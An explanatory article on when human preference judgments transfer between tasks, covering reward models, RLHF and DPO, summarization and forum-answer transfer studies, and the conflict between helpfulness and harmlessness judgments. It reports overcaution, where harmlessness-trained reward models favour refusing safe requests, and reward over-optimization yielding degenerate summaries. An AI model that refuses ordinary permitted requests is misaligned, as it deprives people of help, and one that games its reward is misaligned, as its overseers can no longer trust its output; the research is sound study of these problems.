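# When human preference judgments on one task can be reused for another

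## What is reused when preference judgments are reused

A preference judgment records which of two outputs a person thought was better. Developers of AI systems collect many of these judgments because, for many tasks, people can recognize good work more easily than they can define it. No formula captures a good summary or a tactful reply, but most readers who see two summaries of the same article can pick the one they prefer. Training on these judgments makes a system more likely to produce the kind of output that people picked. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this approach to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed teaching an agent (a program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a robot's controls) from comparisons of its behaviour, without a numerical reward.

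Human preference judgments are expensive to collect. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor among the smaller ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed thousands of hours of paid labelling to collect some 65,000 comparisons of summaries. A team with a new task, a new language or a new group of users therefore has good reason to ask whether it can reuse existing judgments. The setting where people made the judgments is usually called the source, and the setting where a developer wants to use them is called the target. The developer reuses either the recorded choices or a model fitted to them, and neither contains the judges' reasons.

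### From a choice to a score

To make a preference pair, a developer takes a prompt (a question, an instruction, a post to summarize), obtains two responses, usually from language models, and asks a judge to pick the better one. Stiennon and colleagues drew their candidate summaries from the model being trained, the version it started from, and Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, among other sources. Many interfaces also let the judge say how much better one response is. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice before training, so the final data consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

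A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$ gives

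$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. It does so by minimizing, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$L=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair on which the chosen response leads by three points adds 0.05 to the total, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair on which the rejected response leads by three points adds 3.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

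Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes nothing, so a 4 for an answer about cooking and a 2 for an answer about tax law do not show that the cooking answer is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to correct for this in *Helping or Herding?* before they could combine the scores of several reward models. For the same reason, a cut-off tuned on source scores ("discard anything below 1.5") has no guaranteed meaning on the target task. The loss also contains no term for the reason behind a choice, so rewarding any trait that separates chosen from rejected responses will lower it.

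Developers use the scores in several ways. One is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Each answer therefore requires generating n times as much text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself. It usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards the high scorers. The quantity to maximize is

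$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, and KL measures how far the two have drifted apart. The penalty, whose weight is $\beta$, keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model had data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the model that exactly maximizes the RLHF objective. For that model, the reward equals $\beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. DPO therefore replaces $r$ in the loss above with the scaled log-ratio. Training on this loss raises the probability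 of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

### Three forms of reuse

Applying a finished reward model to the target task unchanged, with no labelled target examples, is zero-shot reuse. It is the form of reuse that requires the least work, and it is common in practice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a team can choose a public reward model instead of training one. Any errors that model makes about the target then carry over into the result, because there are no target judgments to correct them.

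A developer who has some target judgments can train the reward model first on the large source collection and then on the smaller target collection. The developer hopes that the model will learn abilities in the first stage that most comparisons require, such as telling a relevant answer from an irrelevant one, and that the second stage will only have to adjust them.

Pooling means training once on a mix of old and new pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models on two public preference collections, Skywork and Tulu, separately and together. Skywork helped more with safety and keeping answers on topic, while Tulu helped more with factual accuracy. For every base model they tried, the mixture scored higher on average across the benchmark than either collection alone. The proportions matter, though. If a developer adds 1,000 target pairs to 100,000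 source pairs and weights them all equally, 99% of the average loss comes from the source, so where the two disagree, the model will mostly learn the source's preferences.

DPO permits the same choices, except that developers reuse the collection of pairs or the language model trained on it. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to use public collections, but saw a problem because the responses in them often come from another language model. To address this, they first fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses, so that it at least resembles the model that wrote them.

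### Four things that can change

Reusing preference judgments is not trivial because the source and target tasks can differ in their prompts, the kind of responses, the criterion and the people judging.

The most visible change when preference judgments are reused is in the prompts, for example from questions about cooking to questions about law, or from English to Korean. Changing the prompts can hurt results even when both collections consist of general chat requests. When Malik and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the Tulu collection with a reward model trained only on Skywork data, the resulting language model did markedly worse on their tests.

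The responses can change while the prompts stay the same. A reward model may be trained only on short answers from weak models and then have to rank long answers from strong ones. RLHF causes this kind of change because training alters what the language model writes. Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to increasing degrees against one fixed reward model and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference, even though the task had not changed.

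The criterion is what the judges were asked to reward, or what they in fact rewarded. Two judges can correctly choose different responses from the same pair if one was told to reward helpfulness and the other caution. What judges reward can also differ from what they were asked to reward. In an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues took over from, researchers had found that their labellers were rewarding a different quality from the one they had in mind. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback.

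Lastly, judgments from one group of people can be reused for another. Paid professionals produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences expressed in that setting carry over to the models' users.

The four changes threaten reuse in different ways. New prompts or new responses don't change the standard of judgment, so the question is whether the reward model can still predict what the judges would choose. A new criterion or a new group of judges can change the right answer itself, and then even a reward model that perfectly reproduces the source judges' choices will be wrong. Most real cases involve several of these changes, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure.

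### An example with accuracy and length

Reuse can fail even when nothing in the source data indicates a problem, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a response has only two traits, accuracy and length, and a reward model's score is a weighted sum of them. In every source pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. The judges give accuracy a weight of 3 and length a weight of 0, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they choose the more accurate answer 95% of the time.

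Suppose three reward models score answers on accuracy and length. The first has weights of 3 on accuracy and 0 on length, the second has 1.5 on each, and the third has 0 on accuracy and 3 on length. On any source pair, the better answer scores higher by the sum of the two weights, which is 3 for every model. The models therefore have the same predictions, loss and pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which a reward model picks the response that the judge picked.

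In the target task, the better answer is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter. Its lead is now the accuracy weight minus the length weight, which is 3, 0 and −3 for the three pairs of weights.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Chance given to the better answer, source | Chance given to the better answer, target | Loss on a target pair where the judge chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
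| (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0, 3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

No amount of source data could distinguish these models, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Ordinary training doesn't find the right one either, because gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and ends near the even split, which predicts preferences in the target no better than chance. Length is a shortcut feature here because it goes with preferred responses in the source but isn't why people prefer them. Real reward models also learn shortcuts, including length.

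The last column shows why even a few target judgments help so much. A single pair in which accuracy and length favor different responses penalizes the length-only model sixty times as much as the accuracy-only model. A second training stage or a pooled collection can exploit that gap, but zero-shot reuse cannot.

Eisenstein and colleagues found something close to this with real models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference pairs, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 performed almost equally well on held-out pairs from the source. For judgments of an assistant's helpfulness, at the largest of the three sizes, average accuracy was 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new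 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Similar accuracy on the source pairs did not ensure similar choices on new responses, which depended on the random seed used in pretraining.

### How to read a transfer result

Most tests of reuse report pairwise accuracy on target pairs, but this number means little without reference points. The lower reference point is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two responses and falls as more are added. Malik and colleagues mostly use one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%.

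The upper reference point is the agreement ceiling, which is how often two human judges agree on the same pairs. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model at 70% is close to that ceiling, but 70% would be poor on pairs where judges agree 95% of the time. A reward model can exceed the ceiling. If each judge independently matches the majority view 84% of the time, two judges agree on only 73% of pairs, but a reward model that always gives the majority view would match a single judge on 84%. The largest reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on the same Reddit judgments reached 79.5%.

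Reuse can produce two kinds of bad result. Negative transfer means that reusing the judgments gives worse results on the target task than not reusing them. If 1,000 target pairs alone give a reward model with 70% accuracy, and the same pairs after a first stage on source judgments give 66%, the transfer is negative, even though 66% is far above chance. Reversed transfer means that accuracy is below 50%, so the reward model systematically favours what target judges reject, as the length-only model does in the example. A reversed model still carries information, since reversing its choices would turn 30% accuracy into 70%. But a developer needs target labels to discover that the choices should be reversed, and people resort to zero-shot reuse when they have no target labels.

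Sampling error makes all of these boundaries uncertain. An accuracy of 65% on 200 target pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65\times0.35/200}$, or about 3.4 points, and a 95% interval from about 58% to 72%. That is clearly better than guessing, but it would not distinguish a mediocre reward model from one at a ceiling of 71%. With 2,000 pairs, the interval shrinks to about 63% to 67%. A result of 46% on 200 pairs has an interval from 39% to 53%, which includes 50%, so it does not establish reversed transfer. These figures assume independent pairs. If many pairs share a prompt or a judge, the true uncertainty is larger.

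Accuracy also doesn't measure a reward model's confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration as well, meaning whether choices the model gives an 80% chance are right about 80% of the time. The length-only model would fail this check badly in the target, where it gives a 95% chance to answers that judges choose 5% of the time.

### Accuracy on fixed pairs and the quality of the trained model

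Developers usually build a reward model to improve a language model, and pairwise accuracy only partly indicates how well it will do that. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the reward function is fitted to comparisons but is later used to train an agent.

The benchmark score is a fairly good guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the score and the quality of the responses each reward model selected from 16 candidates. That makes sense, since picking a winner among candidates is close to what the benchmark tests. The relation was much weaker with PPO. Among the 17 reward models they tried, very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality, provided the reward models matched the language model's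 origins and prompts.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from one collection by flipping different shares of the labels, then treated each in turn as the true human preference. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and 0.61 with that of PPO. The PPO correlation fell steadily as they rewrote more of the prompts used to measure accuracy, which weakens the case for judging a reused reward model by its accuracy on the source task. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran an algorithm related to PPO with 13 reward models on each of four small language models, again using a separate reward model in place of human judges. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The two studies probably differ in part because Wen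 and colleagues' ten models shared a base model and differed only in the noise in their labels.

There are some theoretical reasons for such a weak link. Razin and colleagues proved that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that the language model is likely to write, because the gradient is then almost flat. Whether this happens depends on the language model, so a reward model that separates one model's responses well may barely separate another's. Shang and colleagues add that some scoring errors matter less than others. A wrong score for a response that the model almost never writes has almost no effect, and an undeservedly low score for a mediocre response can even help, because it keeps training from stalling there.

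A reward model is harder to reuse than the judgments it was trained on. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped most sharply when the reward model and the language model started from different fine-tuned models. This happened even though both starting points came from the same Llama base model and some of these reward models ranked near the top of the benchmark. For PPO, they recommend using a good reward model's data and training settings to train a new one from the language model's own lineage.

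## From Reddit summaries to news summaries

Summarization provided one of the first tests of reuse with large language models. Stiennon and colleagues collected all their training comparisons on Reddit posts, about two-thirds of which concerned relationships, then tested the resulting models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The prompts changed a great deal, and so did the responses, since news summaries are longer and often began as bullet points. The criterion hardly changed. Labellers who rated news summaries received the Reddit instructions, amended only to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences flowed and on whether a summary matched the intent of the original.

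The Reddit judgments were also better than those from the project's predecessor, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained separate models for Reddit and news summaries, each on up to 60,000 judgments. Those models learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and labellers still preferred their output to human-written summaries by a wide margin. Copied sentences are usually true, and labellers can check for copying quickly. Reusing those judgments for another task would have carried over the preference for copying. Labellers in the later project did not show this preference on news summaries. Always picking the summary with more copied text matched their choice in 49.6% of pairs.

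### The reward model on news summaries

To test the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose between pairs of summaries from a language model fine-tuned on news. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, with a standard error of 4.3 points. On Reddit pairs from a comparable language model, the reward model agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The reward model's agreement was about three points lower on news, but the ceiling set by agreement between labellers was also about four points lower.

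The result for the smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, is less clear because the paper's main text gives 62.4% and its appendix gives 64.8%. In the appendix, 62.4% is the score for a simple rule of picking the summary with more characters, so the main text may contain the wrong number. If the main text is right, the small reward model did no better on news than this rule. The large model beat the rule by only four points.

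There is some evidence that the reward models had learned more than length. On pairs judged by at least three labellers, the length rule matched the most common choice 57.5% of the time, the small reward model 82.5% and the large one 80%. The standard errors are six to eight points, so these scores don't show which reward model is better, but both are probably better than the length rule.

Both reward models favoured length too much. Labellers edited some Reddit summaries to improve them, and other people then compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the large reward model each preferred it about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so at most 66% of the time. This bias did little damage on news because labellers there favoured longer summaries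 more than they had on Reddit. That was luck, since a shortcut learned on one kind of text can also mislead a reward model on another. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The small reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about two-thirds of the time, while the large one preferred it only a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, so a closing question probably went with good summaries there, which makes the small model's result a minor case of reversed transfer within Reddit.

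### The trained model on news articles

Researchers call a language model trained by reinforcement learning a policy. A reward model transfers if it can rank responses to the target prompts, while a policy transfers if it can write good responses to them, and it keeps any habits it learned on the source prompts. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy only on Reddit posts, so the reward model never scored a news summary during training. They then had the policy summarize news articles, and labellers rated the summaries' overall quality from 1 to 7.

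| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B pretrained model with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B policy trained on Reddit judgments | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
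| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

A model fine-tuned only on Reddit summaries wrote worse news summaries than a pretrained model given some examples in its prompt. Training it on human judgments of Reddit summaries as well raised quality by 0.84 points, almost to the level of a model fine-tuned on news, with summaries a little over half as long as that model's. In this experiment, human judgments carried over to the new task much better than example summaries did.

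Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the policy would have scored even higher if it had written longer summaries. Among its news summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with an extra 0.87 points, and extrapolating this trend to 300 characters would give a score of about 6.3. But the summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 300 is far outside the range of the data.

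The reward model and the policy also differed on length. On pairs of news summaries, the large reward model scored the longer one higher 64.7% of the time, so using it to choose among news summaries would probably have made them longer. The policy still wrote short summaries, as it had learned to do on Reddit, where the task called for fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same human judgments would therefore make news summaries longer or shorter depending on whether a developer reused the reward model or the policy. Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy on news articles with the Reddit reward model, an experiment that would have shown whether the two errors cancel.

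The comparison with the news-trained model is a weaker test than it seems, because that model learned the faults of the human-written references it was trained on. The first three sentences of the article, copied as a summary, scored higher than everything else, including those references. Length explained part of this, but after a statistical correction for it, the copied sentences still scored slightly higher than the references. When Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences, they found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often meant for readers who had already seen the headline.

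The transferred policy had also not been optimized very far against its reward model. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 14, whereas one policy in the researchers' over-optimization experiment reached 250. In that experiment, the over-optimized summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It keeps the gist and still crams in detail, but no labeller would want it. The experiment used Reddit posts, so it gives no estimate of how much optimization the reward model could withstand on news.

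### Repeating the move with five training methods

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used the same Reddit judgments to train two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They started from the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They used another language model, GPT-5-nano, instead of human labellers to compare each summary with the human-written reference. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won, so 50% means that GPT-5-nano chose the model's summary and the reference equally often.

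They compared five methods of preference training, including DPO and PPO. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) splits each pair into one response marked desirable and one marked undesirable, then makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines fine-tuning and preference training in one loss:

$$L=-\log p(y_c|x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{o(y_c|x)}{o(y_r|x)}\right),$$

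where $o=p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a response. The first term teaches the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second penalizes it when the rejected one is too likely by comparison. DPO, KTO and ORPO all learn from a fixed collection of responses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), like PPO, learns from new responses instead. It samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average.

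The table gives win rates for the source-only setting, in which the researchers fine-tuned on Reddit summaries and then trained on Reddit judgments. Karouzos and colleagues also quote a 38-point gap for KTO, but that figure is for a version without fine-tuning. The source-only gap is 30 points.

| Training, on Reddit data only | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
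|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 43.1 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 |

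Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that methods that learn from fixed responses transfer badly. DPO's gap on Llama is more than eight times GRPO's, but I don't think the news column supports their conclusion.

DPO, PPO and GRPO ended within two points of one another on news, and each raised Llama's win rate there by 22 to 24 points over fine-tuning alone. DPO has the large gap because it also did extremely well on Reddit. PPO has a negative gap because Llama's win rate on Reddit fell from 59.6% to 44.3%, a drop that Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to unstable training.

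Before fine-tuning, Llama already had a gap of 29 points between its win rates on Reddit and news. After fine-tuning and DPO, the gap was slightly wider, but the win rate on news had risen from 16% to 58%. The two win rates also use different comparison summaries, Reddit users' own for Reddit and the flawed highlights for news. Llama fine-tuned only on news summaries still won more often on Reddit (66.2%) than on news (54.9%), so the source of the training data doesn't explain all of the gap.

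DPO barely changed OLMo's win rate on either task, so its small gap of about −1 after DPO is not evidence of good transfer. Only ORPO produced a clear gain on news, of about 15 points.

Reuse worked better when the model had first seen the target task. Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, then applied DPO with Reddit judgments alone. The news win rate reached 68.5% for Llama and 66.9% for OLMo, 11 and 27 points higher than after the mixed fine-tuning alone. The benefit depended on the method, since KTO and ORPO added nothing on Llama after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only on news summaries before DPO was less useful. Llama reached 56.8% on news that way, and 65.6% when it was fine-tuned on news summaries and then on Reddit summaries before DPO. That fits the advice of Rafailov and colleagues to make the starting model resemble the source of the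 preference pairs before running DPO.

### Replacing the judgments with synthetic ones

The highest scores on news came from pseudo-labelling, which uses none of the Reddit judgments. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article. Karouzos and colleagues marked each summary as preferred and the human-written highlights as rejected. Nobody compared the individual pairs before training. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's summary 96.5% of the time.

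DPO on these pairs gave Llama a news win rate of 78.5%, compared with 58.1% with Reddit data. Fine-tuning only on the larger model's summaries did better, at 83.4%, so the preference labels added little beyond good examples to imitate. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it.

The gain could have come from the larger model's skill or from using news articles. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues had the same model write summaries of Reddit posts and trained on those. DPO then reached 62.9% on news, about 5 points more than with the original Reddit data and almost 16 points less than with synthetic news data. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the target task.

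DPO also made the summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much their meanings differed, on a scale where identical meanings score 0. Llama scored 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit judgments and 0.07 after DPO on synthetic news pairs. Summaries of different articles also resembled each other, which may matter more than similarity among summaries of the same article. Summaries of a travel piece about a Greek island and a column about football refereeing both opened with "The article discusses". About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed this template, compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones. The larger model's rate was also close to 10%.

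GPT-5-nano could not penalize this repetition, because it compared two summaries of one article at a time. Its instructions were to choose the summary that better covered the important points, with no separate check of whether the statements were true. It had also favoured the larger model's summaries almost every time, so a high win rate partly measures how well the smaller model imitates a style the judge already favours.

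### From engineering questions to cooking questions

Karouzos and colleagues ran a second test with preferences drawn from forum votes. They trained on questions and answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested on those from a forum for cooks. The gaps were close to zero, and the researchers suggest that signs of helpfulness carry over between topics more easily than the style of a news summary does.

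The win rates allow a less encouraging explanation. Untrained Llama already beat the reference answers on cooking 61.4% of the time. It won 61.5% of the time after source-only fine-tuning and DPO, and between 58% and 62% with the other four methods. On engineering questions, fine-tuning reached 60.7% and DPO did not improve on it. Training on the engineering preferences had almost no measurable benefit on either forum, so a small gap is weak evidence about whether they transfer.

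A third test, on safety, produced a clearer success. The researchers trained OLMo on judgments about which of two responses to a cybercrime request was safer, then tested it on requests involving violence. KTO without prior fine-tuning raised the share of responses that an automated moderation tool passed as safe from 36% to 75% on cybercrime. Most of that gain carried over to violence, where the share rose from 48% to 76%.

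The cooking answers did change in ways that the win rates did not show. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The untrained model said that they flavour the gravy. After training on engineering data, Llama gave a numbered list of reasons, saying that the vegetables stop the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. It did not mention gravy and treated roasting as a problem of managing heat and fat.

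To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues wrote a second set of instructions telling GPT-5-nano to reward kitchen vocabulary and a professional cook's manner, and to mark down engineering jargon. The source-only models lost 3 to 4 points. But the model fine-tuned only on cooking answers also lost 3.5 points, so engineering style alone cannot explain the drop.

The researchers also checked the original judge against people, using 60 answers from each forum. It agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. But the annotators needed no expertise in either subject, so the check could not reveal mistakes that only a cook would notice. A model fine-tuned on cooking answers, but not yet trained with DPO, mentioned mirepoix and basting in its answer to the turkey question. It also gave the nonsensical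 advice to leave the vegetables in the oven "because they will burn to a crisp".

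## From helpfulness judgments to harmlessness judgments

In the tests on summaries and forum answers, the judges rewarded much the same qualities in the source and the target. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) changed what the judges rewarded and kept much of the rest the same in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two sets of judgments about conversations with an AI assistant, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one set did "much worse than chance" on the other.

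### One interface, two questions

Workers chatted with a language model that gave two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. For the helpfulness collection, they asked for help with tasks such as writing or planning and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness collection, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response.

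Many of the same people probably worked on both collections, since Bai and colleagues often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task if the content upset them. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The resulting labels were noisy, and workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of pairs.

The main experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A reward model for harmlessness should give harmful responses low scores, so training treated the response that a red-teamer picked as the rejected one.

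### Opposite preferences

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on different mixtures of the two collections. They varied the share of harmlessness judgments from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and kept the total at 42,000 comparisons. When the training data included no judgments on one criterion, accuracy on that criterion fell far below 50%.

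*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. One response refuses to assist with something illegal, and the other is the article. A worker looking for the more helpful response would pick the article, and so would a worker looking for the more harmful one, but the second worker's choice counts against it. A reward model trained on helpfulness gives high scores to responses that do what the user asked, even when the request is harmful and harmlessness judgments would reject them. Training on harmlessness instead rewards refusals, which lowers the scores of good answers to ordinary questions.

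If doing what the user asked had no bearing on harmlessness, accuracy would be near 50%. It is lower because doing what the user asked counts for a response when judging helpfulness and against it when judging harmlessness. Length had a similar effect in the earlier example with accuracy and length, but there it was a shortcut that a better reward model could have avoided. Here, doing what the user asked is the reason helpfulness judges prefer a response.

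Bai and colleagues show their accuracies as curves, while Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) provide numbers for smaller models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on Bai and colleagues' public data. A third of the models were trained on helpfulness, a third on harmlessness and a third on both. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five tests with two responses per prompt, so guessing would score 50%.

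| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| Safe requests that sound dangerous; answering is right (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Unsafe requests; refusing is right (XSTest) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Dangerous requests; refusing is right (RewardBench) | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Instructions with a tempting wrong answer (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

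The helpfulness models almost never preferred a refusal of a dangerous request. Reversing their choices would raise their accuracy on those requests from 0.2% to 99.8%, but would lower it from 91% to 9% on safe requests that merely sound dangerous. The harmlessness models score almost the same as these reversed models would. Both would therefore favour refusal whether or not the request was unsafe.

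The harmlessness models may do well in the last row because they give low scores to anything that looks helpful, and in this test the answer that looks helpful is often the wrong one. The two accuracies add up to 98%, close to the 100% that would result if each model always chose the response that the other rejected. This explanation is simpler than Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against misleading answers.

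The reversal doesn't appear in every experiment. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the harmlessness half of the same public data, it scored 49.5% on helpfulness pairs, about the same as guessing. They used a different language model from Bai and colleagues, which may explain the difference. A score near 50% can also result from reversed choices on some pairs and correct choices on others. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, does provide other evidence that the criteria conflict. Among the strongest reward models it tested, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness.

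### Training on both collections

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, and the models learned both criteria. The largest models had nearly the same average accuracy across a wide range of proportions, with steep drops only when almost all the data was of one type. Small models did clearly best with a more even mixture. The researchers also gave harmlessness pairs more weight in the loss because they had fewer of them. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

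Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar pattern in one of their two model families, SmolLM2. The smallest SmolLM2 model scored about 70% on held-out pairs when trained on either criterion alone, but 64% when trained on both. Training on both lowered the largest model's accuracy by only about one point. In the other family, GPT-2, the largest model lost about six points, though its results varied widely between training runs. Training on both also left some of the reversal in place, as these models still preferred the harmful response more often than not on the dangerous requests in the table.

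Bai and colleagues suggest that a pooled reward model may learn to recognize the type of request and then apply the matching criterion. This is plausible given another of their experiments, which measured how far a model's internal activity on a request was from its usual activity on helpfulness requests. Without any harmful examples, the best version of this measure scored a random red-teaming request as more unusual than a random helpfulness request about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the rate rose to 94%. Detection was also better in larger models, which fits their lower sensitivity to the mixture.

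In small models, the two criteria seem to interfere with each other in the neurons they share. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the most active tenth of neurons in the helpfulness models and in the harmlessness models. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in a pooled model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons specific to one criterion lowered them by at most 1.2 points. They then replaced the shared neurons' activity in the pooled model with that from each single-criterion model. On harmlessness tests, the two replacements tended to move accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that these neurons encode conflicting information. On helpfulness tests, there was almost no such tendency.

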